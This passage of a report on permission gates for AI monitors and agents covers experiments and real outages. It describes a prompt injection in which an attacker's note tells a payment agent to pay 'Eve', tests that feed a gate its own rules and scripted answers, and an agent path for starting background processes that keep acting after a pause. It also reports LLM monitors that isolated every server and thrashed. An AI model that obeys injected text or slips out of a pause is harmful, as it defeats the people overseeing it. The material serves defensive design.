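| One isolation per step | 62 |
| Three actions per step | 12 |
| Weight change of 50 points | 120 |

Every model ran with the caps, so these numbers can't show how much harm the caps prevented. Some of the blocked proposals were probably correct. Most breaches of the isolation cap came from the Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, and three of the four Qwen3 models never isolated a healthy server. For those three, the cap probably delayed the isolation of a second faulty server by at least ten seconds.

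Chauhan and Pendyala's worst result casts doubt on their argument that the isolation cap prevented the kind of overreaction that produced the worst results. With three servers, one small model's interventions raised the client error rate to about 13 percent, nearly eight times what it would have been with no intervention. The faulty server failed on only 5 percent of requests, so even sending it all the traffic could not explain that rate. The model had probably isolated all three servers, leaving the load balancer with nowhere to send requests. A cap of one isolation per step allows this in three successive steps, and no model exceeded the cap in any three-server run. Requiring at least two servers to stay in service would have prevented it.

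The caps did not prevent thrashing either. In about 80 percent of all runs, at least one server moved repeatedly in and out of service. In 149 runs, the model isolated exactly the faulty servers at some point, but in 83 of those (56 percent) it had undone this by the end. A model can isolate a server in one step and restore it in the next without exceeding any per-step cap.

The monitor's instructions probably contributed. It was supposed to restore traffic gradually once a server's error rate had stayed at zero for several readings. But an isolated server returns no errors because it receives no new requests, just as a paused refund agent issues no refunds. Putting a server back into service is a reasonable way to test whether it has recovered, but in these trials the server never had. A gate could have required a separate health test before each return, or made the monitor wait longer after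 each failed return.

### When one check changes what another has approved

Chauhan and Pendyala's gate alters some proposals instead of refusing them. This is risky when a gate has several checks, because one check may change a proposal after another has approved it. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) studies this problem in a gate on an agent's own actions. The agent orders stock for a shop, and the gate makes three checks: whether the data behind the order is sound, whether the agent may place an order of that value, and whether the budget covers it.

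In one case, the agent proposed an order worth 31.06, and its limit was 35.54. The failure happened as follows:

1. The authority check compared 31.06 with the limit and approved the order.
2. The data check found that the recorded unit cost was unreliable and replaced it with a trusted figure.
3. The corrected order was worth 40.02, but the authority check did not run again.
4. The order went through at 4.48 above the limit.

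Besanson's remedy is to make the correction first, recalculate everything that depends on it, and then run every check on the final version. In this case, the gate refers the order to a person. The method produced no violations in the trial's 30 repetitions, each with different random data. In the first repetition, 239 of 10,164 orders exceeded their limit when the checks ran only once. That share can't be used to estimate the rate in real shops, because Besanson deliberately set each limit halfway between the original and corrected values.

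With a second correction, the sequence of changes also matters. Besanson adds a check that reduces an order until it fits the budget. Suppose the agent orders ten units at a recorded cost of 8 each, the correct cost is 12, and the budget is 100. If the gate corrects the cost first, the order comes to 120, so the gate reduces it to eight units costing 96. If it checks the budget first, the ten units appear to cost 80, so the gate leaves the quantity unchanged. Correcting the cost then raises the total to 120, which is over budget. The two sequences gave different results in 86 of the 243 combinations Besanson tested, and in 150 of 200 further combinations chosen at random.

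Besanson therefore always applies the data correction before the budget reduction. This works for two corrections, but with three or more, each change could make another one necessary, and the gate might never reach a final version. The method also assumes that the budget and other conditions don't change between the last check and the order.

A monitor's gate could fail in the same way. Suppose the retailer's gate approves an undo of step 418, and other code then changes the number to the latest step, 419. Step 419 cancelled a wrong refund, so the altered undo restores that refund. ARBITER's gate avoids this problem by refusing unsuitable proposals instead of rewriting their targets. A gate that does alter proposals should check each altered version as a new proposal.

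### Two more ways in which checks interfere

Combining checks into a single score can let a proposal through even though one check refused it. Suppose each check i gives a score sᵢ from 0 to 1, where 0 is a refusal, and has a weight wᵢ. The gate permits a proposal if the weighted total reaches a threshold τ. Besanson shows that a refused proposal can pass exactly when

τ ≤ W − w_min,

where W is the sum of the weights and w_min is the smallest of them. With three checks of weight 1, a threshold of 2.5 makes every refusal final, but a threshold of 2 lets two approvals outvote one refusal. Besanson also tried 264 settings on every combination of verdicts from three checks. Under the worst setting, 48 of the 98 combinations that should have stopped an action let it proceed. If each check is meant to have a veto, the gate should simply refuse whenever any check refuses.

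Checks can also interfere over time, through data the gate stores. Besanson's data check replaces suspicious values with the last value it accepted. If it accepts a wrong but plausible value, it may later use that value to "correct" a good order. This happened an average of 14.7 times per repetition in a trial with daily orders. Trusting a value only after three consistent readings cut the average to 0.2, and using the median of the last three accepted values cut it to 1.8. In a second trial, with weekly orders, the averages were 1.8 without protection, 0.07 with the first remedy and 0.13 with the second. The remedies could not meet Besanson's preset test of an improvement in every repetition, because some weekly repetitions had no such errors even without protection.

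Rollback similarly depends on stored data. If the retailer's gate saves the agent's state after an unnoticed mistake, restoring that state brings the mistake back.

### A model describes the action and fixed rules decide

A gate can use a language model without letting it give the verdict. Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, built such a gate for an AI agent's own tool calls. A model answers five questions about each proposed call:

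| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | Yes, no |
| Is the user's goal clear? | Clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
| Could the action do irreversible harm or expose private data? | High risk, low risk |
| Does the tool serve the user's goal? | Directly, as a prerequisite, as support, no |
| Do the details of the call fit the user's request? | Yes, no |

There are only 96 possible sets of answers, so an auditor can check how the rules handle each one. The gate applies the first rule that fits and rejects the call if none does. When it rejects a call, it returns the reason so that the agent can try again.

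In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to repay Bob $1,500. While reading the transaction list, the agent finds a note in which an attacker, Eve, tells it to send her the money. The model labels the payment tool as serving the user's goal but the recipient as not matching the request. A fixed rule then blocks the payment to Eve, but the agent can still pay Bob.

The main trial put similar attacks into 7,545 test cases for each of two models, Qwen3-235B and MiniMax-M2.7. A further trial used a smaller model. The same model ran the agent and answered the gate's questions.

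| Model | Attacks that succeeded, without the gate → with it | User tasks completed, without the gate → with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 26.5% → 0% | 62.4% → 50.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.9% → 0.1% | 62.8% → 53.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.0% → 1.5% | 45.6% → 31.9% |

The 0.1 percent for MiniMax is six cases. Ma and colleagues examined them and found that the agent mentioned the attacker's target in its reasoning but never made the harmful call.

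The security results are strong, but the attacks came from only five fixed templates. In a harder test, the gate received 95 harmful calls directly, along with text that revealed its questions and rules and told the model how to answer. The gate refused all 95, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 4 percent for attacks of this kind. A different attack might succeed more often.

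Task completion fell mostly in three open-ended groups of tasks, where outside instructions can be useful. With Qwen3-235B, it fell from 45 to 9 percent for shopping, from 61 to 15 percent for everyday tasks, and from 69 to 19 percent for work on GitHub, a site for sharing code. An agent can often try again after a refusal, but a gate on a monitor that refused useful proposals this often could let a fraud continue.

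### Whether the fixed rules made a difference

Ma and colleagues also asked the same models for a direct verdict on a sample of cases. With Qwen3-235B, agents completed 29 percent of tasks under the five-question gate and 13 percent under direct verdicts. With MiniMax, the figures were 46 and 42 percent. No more than 0.6 percent of attacks succeeded under either method. In this comparison, the main benefit of fixed rules was fewer unnecessary refusals.

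The rules reduced inconsistency only a little. Ma and colleagues submitted each of 50 proposed calls to the gate 20 times. Its verdict never changed for 21 of them, compared with 16 for the direct judge, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gate permitted and refused each of the other 29 calls at least once, even though its rules were supposed to be fixed, because the model's answers varied. This gate therefore has the same weakness as a direct judge when a monitor keeps submitting the same proposal.

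Fixed rules also can't detect whether the model's answers are correct. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this limit, although the separate answers show which judgement led to a wrong decision.

The retailer would need different questions, because nobody asks its monitor for a particular intervention. Its questions might include whether the evidence supports a pause and whether the proposed undo would reverse a correction. Ma and colleagues' first two questions depend only on the user's original request, so an attacker's text cannot affect the answers. The retailer could similarly withhold customer messages from the model while it answers some of the questions.

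### How many actions reach the gate

All these results concern proposals that reached a gate. *guardscope* measures how many of an AI agent's own actions reach one. It identifies 15 paths by which an agent can act, such as calling a tool over the web, writing a file directly or scheduling a job to run later. It compares eight arrangements, from no control to a control in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

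For the measurements, the software replays the same 15 actions in each arrangement, without a language model. A separate sensor in the kernel records what happened, and the software compares this record with the control's log. If the sensor recorded an action that has no matching decision in the log, that action bypassed the control.

| Position of the control | Paths it should always check, of 15 | Test actions it checked, of 15 |
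|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of web-based tools | 1 | Only the web-based tool calls |
| Agent software's permission system, plus a gateway | 5 | 7 |
| Operating system's kernel | 13 | 7 |

The middle column comes from an analysis of the designs. The 15 test actions used only four of the paths, so most of that analysis remains untested. ActPlane, the kernel-level product tested, caught less than its position allows. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message because it didn't monitor the relevant operations.

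Combining controls helps only if they cover different paths. The permission system and gateway checked all seven tool calls, and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions, so together they would have checked 14 of the 15. Five paths bypass every control outside the kernel, so a second gateway would not cover them.

One of these five paths matters for interventions because it lets an agent start a background process that keeps running after the tool call ends. If the refund agent did this, the process might keep issuing refunds after the agent was paused, even though the gate had permitted the pause and the platform had confirmed it.

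These figures measure only coverage, so an action counts as checked even if the control makes the wrong decision about it. They also don't show how often a monitor's interventions bypass its gate, but the retailer could measure that in the same way, by triggering a pause, a resume and an undo through every known route, then comparing the platform's log with the gate's audit trail.

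## What deployed systems and accidents show

The experiments on gates each lasted minutes, mostly against faults that researchers had prepared. Related mechanisms have run on real systems for decades, and some have failed badly enough for operators or investigators to publish an account. Almost all of these cases involve conventional automation, such as autoscalers, routers and flight controls. They provide good evidence about timers, outdated readings and missing limits, but little about how well a monitor can judge an AI agent.

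### Autoscaling timers

The autoscaler in Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* takes readings every 15 seconds by default and calculates

desired copies = ⌈current copies × reading / target⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With ten copies at 90 percent processor use and a target of 60 percent, the result is 15 copies. The autoscaler makes no change while the reading is within 10 percent of the target, which here means between 54 and 66 percent.

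By default, the autoscaler adds copies without delay, but before removing any, it uses the highest number of copies it has calculated as necessary in the past 300 seconds. This stabilisation window depends on recent readings, whereas a cooldown depends on the time since the last change. Suppose a service running 20 copies needs only 12 most of the time, but needs all 20 during a brief peak every four minutes. The window always contains a peak, so the autoscaler never removes a copy. With a 300-second cooldown on removals instead, it could cut the service to 12 copies about every five minutes and add eight back at the next peak.

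| Default | Adding capacity | Removing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes, waiting time | None | 300 seconds of lower results |
| Kubernetes, largest change in 15 seconds | Double, or four more copies if that is greater | Down to the minimum |
| AWS EC2, simple scaling | 300 seconds after the last change | 300 seconds after the last change |
| AWS EC2, target tracking and step scaling | No wait for the cooldown | Blocked while new servers warm up |

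AWS also sets a default cooldown of 300 seconds for step policies on its other services. Operators can change all these values, and the long use of 300 seconds is not evidence that it suits a refund agent.

Kubernetes slows removals to avoid deleting a copy and then having to recreate it moments later. Keeping an unnecessary copy also costs only some money, while removing a needed one makes users wait until a replacement has started. The retailer's timer delays only resumptions, based on the same reasoning.

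Not all guidance favors slow removals. For simple scaling, AWS suggests a shorter cooldown for removals than for additions, because shutting a server down takes less time than launching one and an idle server costs money. That advice is based on how soon a change shows its effect, whereas the Kubernetes window also guards against mistaken changes.

The Kubernetes autoscaler applies the same caution when readings are missing. If the other readings would lead it to remove copies, it assumes that each copy without a reading is running exactly at its target. If they would lead it to add copies, it assumes that the copies without readings are idle. Suppose the target is 60 percent use, eight of ten copies report 30 percent, and the other two report nothing. The autoscaler counts those two at 60 percent, which raises the average from 30 to 36 percent, so it would keep six copies instead of five.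 If it scales on several measurements and one is unavailable, it can still add copies but does not remove any.

However, the default settings delay a removal without limiting its size. Once every result in the window is low, the autoscaler may go straight to the minimum, so a faulty reading that lasts more than five minutes can lead it to remove most of a service in one step. Operators can limit the rate of removal. In one example from the documentation, the autoscaler may remove four copies or 10 percent of them each minute, whichever is more. Going from 80 copies to ten would then take about 13 minutes, which gives staff some time to notice a mistake. Kubernetes' *Configurable scale up/down velocity for HPA*, the design proposal for these settings, includes slower options, such as removing one copy every ten minutes or leaving all removals to a separate process.

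### Route flap damping

Internet routers have used a more elaborate timer since the 1990s, and researchers have measured its side effects. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which blocks of addresses they can reach. A route flaps when it repeatedly disappears and returns. In the early 1990s, a single faulty line could trigger updates to every core router on the internet, and the extra work sometimes crashed routers. Engineers responded in 1993 by developing route flap damping, which makes a router temporarily ignore a neighbour's route that has changed too often.

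*BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998) set out the standard version of this technique. One goal was to reduce the load on routers without slowing recovery for routes that are usually stable.

The router keeps a penalty for each route from each neighbour. Each change adds a fixed amount, and between changes the penalty p decays exponentially:

p(t′) = p(t) e^(−λ(t′ − t)).

With the usual half-life of 15 minutes, λ is ln(2)/15 per minute. Under the defaults of the manufacturer Cisco, a withdrawal adds 1,000 and a change in the route's details adds 500. The router suppresses the route when the penalty exceeds 2,000 and uses it again when the penalty falls below 750. If P is the penalty after the last change, the wait in minutes is

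15 × log₂(P/750),

up to a maximum of 60. Three withdrawals at two-minute intervals bring the penalty to about 2,740, so the router ignores the route for 28 minutes.

The two thresholds are a form of hysteresis. Because the penalty decays, the router tolerates an occasional change but blocks a burst. In 2002, network operators widely credited damping with keeping the internet stable, although nobody had rigorously measured its effect.

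Mao, Govindan and colleagues (2002) showed in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* that damping could suppress a sound route after a single interruption. In their main example, five routers all connect to each other, and only router 1 has a direct route to the destination. An outside router, X, reaches the destination through router 5.

1. Router 1 loses its route and withdraws it.
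2. Router 5 still has old alternatives that run through routers 2, 3 and 4. All of them depend on router 1, but router 5 cannot tell.
3. Router 5 announces three of these alternatives to X, one after another, and then withdraws the route.
4. X adds 500 for each announcement and 1,000 for the withdrawal. The penalty reaches almost 2,500, and X suppresses the route.
5. Router 1 recovers and announces its route again, but X ignores it.

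By the formula above, X would wait about 25 minutes before using the route again, and it has no other way to reach the destination. The damping rule worked as designed, but it counted messages about one interruption as four separate interruptions.

In simulations, larger groups of connected routers took up to an hour to recover with damping on, and under 30 seconds with it off. The problem also appeared in 11 of 50 simulated runs of a small network that other researchers had observed on the real internet. Mao and colleagues reproduced it on Cisco and Juniper routers in a laboratory. Real traffic records from two archives, each covering one day, contained 8,533 and 6,828 suspicious sequences of announcements that could have triggered suppression, but the records don't show how often they did.

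Timers on different routers can also interfere with each other. When one router starts using a route again, it sends updates to its neighbours, and these updates may raise the neighbours' penalties for that route. Pei, Massey and Zhang found in simulations that damping behaved as intended only when a route flapped persistently. After a single flap, the false suppression that Mao and colleagues described caused just 30 percent of the delay, and timer interactions also added to the delay.

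Mao and colleagues proposed that routers ignore a run of changes that all make a route better or all make it worse, since such a run usually comes from one event. In their simulations, this removed the false suppressions and needed at most eight extra messages to catch a route that really was flapping. Network operators showed no interest in the proposal.

The European operators' group RIPE advised against route-flap damping altogether. Smith and Panigl (2006), in *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations On Route-flap Damping*, reported a case in which one route withdrawal produced 41 events a few networks away. Routers had also become powerful enough to handle the updates, so damping now did more harm than the problem it addressed.

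The advice changed again after a study found that 3 percent of prefixes produced 36 percent of the updates at one router over one week in 2010. *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations on Route Flap Damping* (Bush, Pelsser and colleagues, 2013) therefore recommended damping with a suppression threshold of at least 6,000. *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014), published as the internet standards document RFC 7196, gave the same minimum and advised cautious operators to use at least 12,000.

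| Suppression threshold | Prefixes suppressed in the week | Share of all prefixes | Fewer updates than without damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43,342 | 13.16% | 47% |
| 6,000 | 4,352 | 1.32% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 720 | 0.22% | 11% |
| 20,000 | 261 | 0.08% | 7% |

Raising the threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 avoids suppressing nine in ten of the prefixes suppressed at the lower setting and keeps about 40 percent of the benefit. The earlier RIPE document cites the same study but gives higher shares of suppressed prefixes, including 2.1 percent at 6,000 and 0.63 percent at 12,000. Its figures for updates are almost identical, and both sets of figures support the higher thresholds.

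RFC 7196 recommends that manufacturers keep their default settings so that existing networks do not change behaviour unexpectedly. An operator who turns on damping without changing those defaults therefore gets a threshold that the RFC describes as overly aggressive.

The settings also depend on each other. With a reuse threshold of 750 and a half-life of 15 minutes, a penalty of 750 × 2⁴, or 12,000, takes 60 minutes to decay. That is the default maximum, so the penalty is effectively capped at about 12,000. An operator who raised only the suppression threshold to 12,000 might never suppress anything. Pelsser and colleagues note this ceiling and require manufacturers to raise a second, internal limit to at least 50,000.

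The retailer could repeat the original mistake by adding a second monitor that reads the same payment data. One suspicious refund would then produce two proposals, and a penalty or budget based on the number of proposals would count it as two incidents. The gate should therefore group proposals by the evidence behind them. RFC 7196 also allows a kind of shadow mode, in which the router calculates penalties without suppressing any routes.

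### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

In two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, an automatic system intervened repeatedly because of false sensor readings. The system, called MCAS, lowered the aircraft's nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acted when a sensor indicated that the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but the original MCAS used only one at a time.

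The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), examined this design before it let the aircraft return to service. As FAA (2020) set out in the summary of that review, a false reading could start the following loop:

1. The sensor continuously reports a high angle, although the real angle is normal.
2. MCAS moves the stabiliser to push the nose down.
3. The pilots hold a trim switch to move the stabiliser back, then release it.
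4. The release resets MCAS.
5. After five seconds, the reading is still high, so MCAS pushes the nose down again.

The loop could continue for as long as the pilots kept correcting it with the switch. Even a brief correction reset the system.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed shortly after take-off, a Lion Air flight from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, according to the FAA's *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019). Everyone on both aircraft died.

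MCAS had no separate gate, but the five-second wait worked like a very short cooldown. A longer wait would have given the pilots more time to respond, but the pushes would still have added up unless the pilots fully reversed each one before the next. The design lacked a comparison with the second sensor, a limit on repeated activations for the same event, and an adequate limit on the total effect. The pilots' correction also let MCAS start again, even though a person's correction is some evidence that the automation is wrong. A similar rule at the retailer would let the monitor pause the refund agent again seconds after an employee had checked and restarted it.

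Boeing's redesign changed all three parts:

| Part | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One sensor | Both sensors; if they differ too much, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight |
| Repetition | Again five seconds after the pilots release the switch | Once per high-angle event; again only after the measured angle has fallen below the threshold |
| Total effect | Repeated pushes could add up | A limit on MCAS's overall authority |

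Sassofia (2020), an aviation training company, describes the sensor comparison and adds that the flight deck shows when the system has switched itself off. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* reports that the comparison takes place after the flight computers process the readings, so it also catches processing errors.

Under the new repetition rule, MCAS can act again only after a measured change in the aircraft, so if a sensor is stuck on a high reading, MCAS acts once and then stays inactive. The three changes also back one another up. If both sensors gave the same false reading, comparing them would not reveal the error, but the other two limits would still apply.

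Two sensors can show that one of them is wrong but not which one. Boeing could handle a disagreement by switching MCAS off because, as Leeham News explains, the aircraft can fly without it. But if the retailer's monitor switched itself off when its reading of the chat disagreed with the payment system, the refund agent would carry on unsupervised. It would be safer to pause the agent and call a member of staff.

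Better records alone would not have prevented the second crash, because the FAA already had evidence of the danger. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the first crash, it issued an emergency directive that gave pilots a procedure for unwanted stabiliser movement. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA also had an internal analysis that projected further accidents, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised the software. It did not ground the aircraft until March 2019.

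The pilots could have had more information. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* notes that Boeing had rejected the idea of an indicator light for MCAS. Unlike such a light, a record that staff read the next day cannot alert them during an intervention. The retailer therefore has a reason to show an employee every intervention on the agent as it happens, especially when the employee is also trying to correct the agent.

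### Facebook's audit tool

Facebook, the company now called Meta, had a check that closely resembled a permission gate. A tool audited the commands that could change its backbone, the network that links its data centres, and was supposed to stop dangerous ones. On 4 October 2021 it let one through. Facebook (2021) gave this sequence:

1. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the backbone's capacity disconnected the whole backbone instead.
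2. The audit tool should have stopped the command, but a bug prevented it.
3. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into network addresses, lost contact with the data centres.
4. The servers treated this as a sign that their own connections were faulty and withdrew the routes that led to them.
5. The rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook, although the DNS servers still worked.

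The outage lasted about six hours, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Reveals The Cause Of Its 6-hour Outage* (2021).

The permission check already covered this command, so another rule for the same tool might not have helped. The tool needed better testing, or a second, simpler limit elsewhere. For example, routers could refuse any command that would take more than a small share of the backbone out of service at once, regardless of the command's purpose. A cooldown would have been useless because one command did all the damage.

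The DNS servers' reaction was a separate automatic intervention that made sense for each server individually. When one location loses contact with the data centres, it should withdraw from the internet so that users reach a healthy one. On that day every location withdrew at the same time. A rule that kept a minimum number of locations visible would not have restored Facebook's apps, since the data centres were still unreachable. But many of the internal tools that engineers needed for the repair failed because DNS had failed, and the rule might have kept some of them working.

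Engineers had also lost their normal network access and their separate emergency network. They had to travel to the data centres, where strict physical security and equipment designed to be hard to modify slowed them further. Facebook still considered that security worth the slower recovery.

If the retailer's audit trail, staff login and manual stop all ran on the same platform as the refund agent, one fault could similarly disable them all. An audit trail could help explain a fault like Facebook's, but it helps during the outage only if staff can open it.

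During the recovery, engineers raised the load gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and restoring every service at once could have overloaded electrical systems and caused new crashes. In earlier exercises, the engineers had taken a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, but they had never simulated the loss of the entire backbone.

Facebook has not disclosed enough to show what kind of check would have caught the bug. According to Communications of the ACM, the exact command, the audit tool and the bug are uncertain, and a company spokesman declined to add to the original account.

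### Amazon Web Services in October 2025

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) report *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an AWS outage in October 2025 that involved both an outdated check and interventions that kept reversing each other. The first fault affected DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

One program, the DNS Planner, monitors DynamoDB's load balancers and regularly proposes a plan for which addresses customers should use. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, independently apply the plans. Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

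1. One Enactor checked its plan and began, but unusual delays forced it to retry several updates.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor applied one of the newest plans and then started a clean-up that deletes much older ones.
4. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its earlier check was now out of date.
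5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use. The regional address no longer led to any server.
6. With the active plan gone, the system was in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor could apply another plan. Engineers had to repair it by hand.

This was a large-scale failure caused by the gap between check and use. Each update was already a transaction, which kept two Enactors from mixing parts of their plans but did not stop an older plan from replacing a newer one. Checking the plan's age inside each transaction would have closed the gap, because the delayed Enactor's update would then have failed.

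Two permission rules could also have stopped the sequence at step 5. One would forbid deleting a plan that is in use, and the other would forbid leaving a regional address without servers. Neither rule requires knowing how the plans got out of order. The first works like pinning an entry in a bounded audit trail.

A cooldown would have been unreliable here. If it had started when the second Enactor updated the regional address, it might have blocked the old plan that followed. But if the old plan had been applied first, the cooldown would have blocked the new one.

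The second fault came several hours later, in the Network Load Balancer service. AWS had restored DynamoDB, but the system that sends network settings to new servers had a backlog.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m., 19 October | DynamoDB's regional address stops working |
| 12:38 a.m., 20 October | Engineers trace the outage to DNS |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the DNS information |
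| 5:30 a.m. | Connection errors begin on some load balancers |
| 6:52 a.m. | AWS's monitoring detects the health-check problem |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off automatic failover, which ends the errors |
| 2:09 p.m. | Engineers switch it back on |

The health-check system brought new servers into service before their network settings had fully arrived. Some checks failed even though the equipment being checked was healthy, and results alternated between failure and success. The system removed capacity from DNS after a failure and put it back after the next success. This alternation added to the health-check system's load and delayed further checks. The delays triggered an automatic failover that took capacity in whole zones (separate groups of data centres) out of service.

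From 7:04 a.m., the false health-check failures also caused other automation to shut down servers behind Lambda, a service that runs customers' code, while AWS still had trouble launching replacements. Redshift, a data warehouse, had a related problem. When credentials expired, its software started replacing the underlying servers. The replacements could not launch, so some customers' clusters were stuck partway through the change and unavailable. Checking that a replacement was ready before intervening would have avoided that.

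This is thrashing, but an ordinary cooldown could have made it worse. If the system had removed capacity immediately and waited before returning it, healthy equipment would have stayed out of service for longer. The retailer's one-sided timer works this way, and it suits the refund agent only because a wrong pause does less harm than a wrong resume. For the load balancers, removing capacity was the dangerous action. Requiring several failed checks in a row before each removal would have prevented some of the switching back and forth, and ignoring new servers until their settings had arrived would have addressed its cause.

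AWS promised to add a "velocity control" that would cap how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover between zones. Such a cap limits the damage even if the health checks are wrong for hours, which a cooldown cannot do if the removals accumulate. But the cap also keeps some equipment in service when it really is faulty, and capping each load balancer does not limit the total capacity removed across thousands of them.

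In response to the first fault, AWS had already disabled the DNS Planner and Enactors worldwide. It said it would fix the timing flaw and add protection against incorrect plans before switching the automation back on.

A smaller failure in the same outage involved an actual access check. AWS's Support Center moved to another region as planned, but a system that supplies account information began to return invalid answers. AWS had designed the Support Center to skip this system if it failed to respond properly, but had not planned for answers that looked usable and were wrong. As a result, the Support Center locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. The retailer's gate has the same weakness if it has a rule for a payment system that stops responding but none for one that returns impossible figures, such as a refund total that falls during the day.

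### Why accidents cannot give failure rates

Accident reports can't show how often a check fails, because they cover only some of its failures and leave out how many times it could have failed. Facebook's audit tool missed one harmful command in October 2021. If it had checked ten such commands by then, its miss rate was at least 10%, but if it had checked 100,000, the rate could be as low as 0.001%. Facebook's account doesn't give the number it stopped, and companies seldom publish successful denials because there is no accident to explain.

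Publicly reported failures are an unrepresentative sample. AWS's list of published post-event summaries contains seven entries from August 2019 to October 2025, all for large disruptions that customers noticed. The list would not include a case in which a gate wrongly permitted an intervention and reversed it a minute later.

Wrong refusals are even less visible. The lockout from AWS's Support Center became public as a detail of a much larger outage. If the retailer's system wrongly refused a pause, probably no one would ever investigate.

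Accounts of accidents may also overstate the value of extra checks. After a failure, it is easy to name a rule that would have prevented it, but the account doesn't show how often that rule would block a useful intervention in normal operation. The first version of route flap damping was a reasonable response to router crashes, but its effect on sound routes went largely unstudied for almost a decade.

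The later research on damping comes closest to providing an error rate, because it followed all the prefixes at one router for a week, not just those involved in an outage. But it counted only how many prefixes each threshold would suppress, not how many of those suppressions were mistakes. The retailer could estimate its own error rates by having staff review a random sample of permitted and denied proposals.
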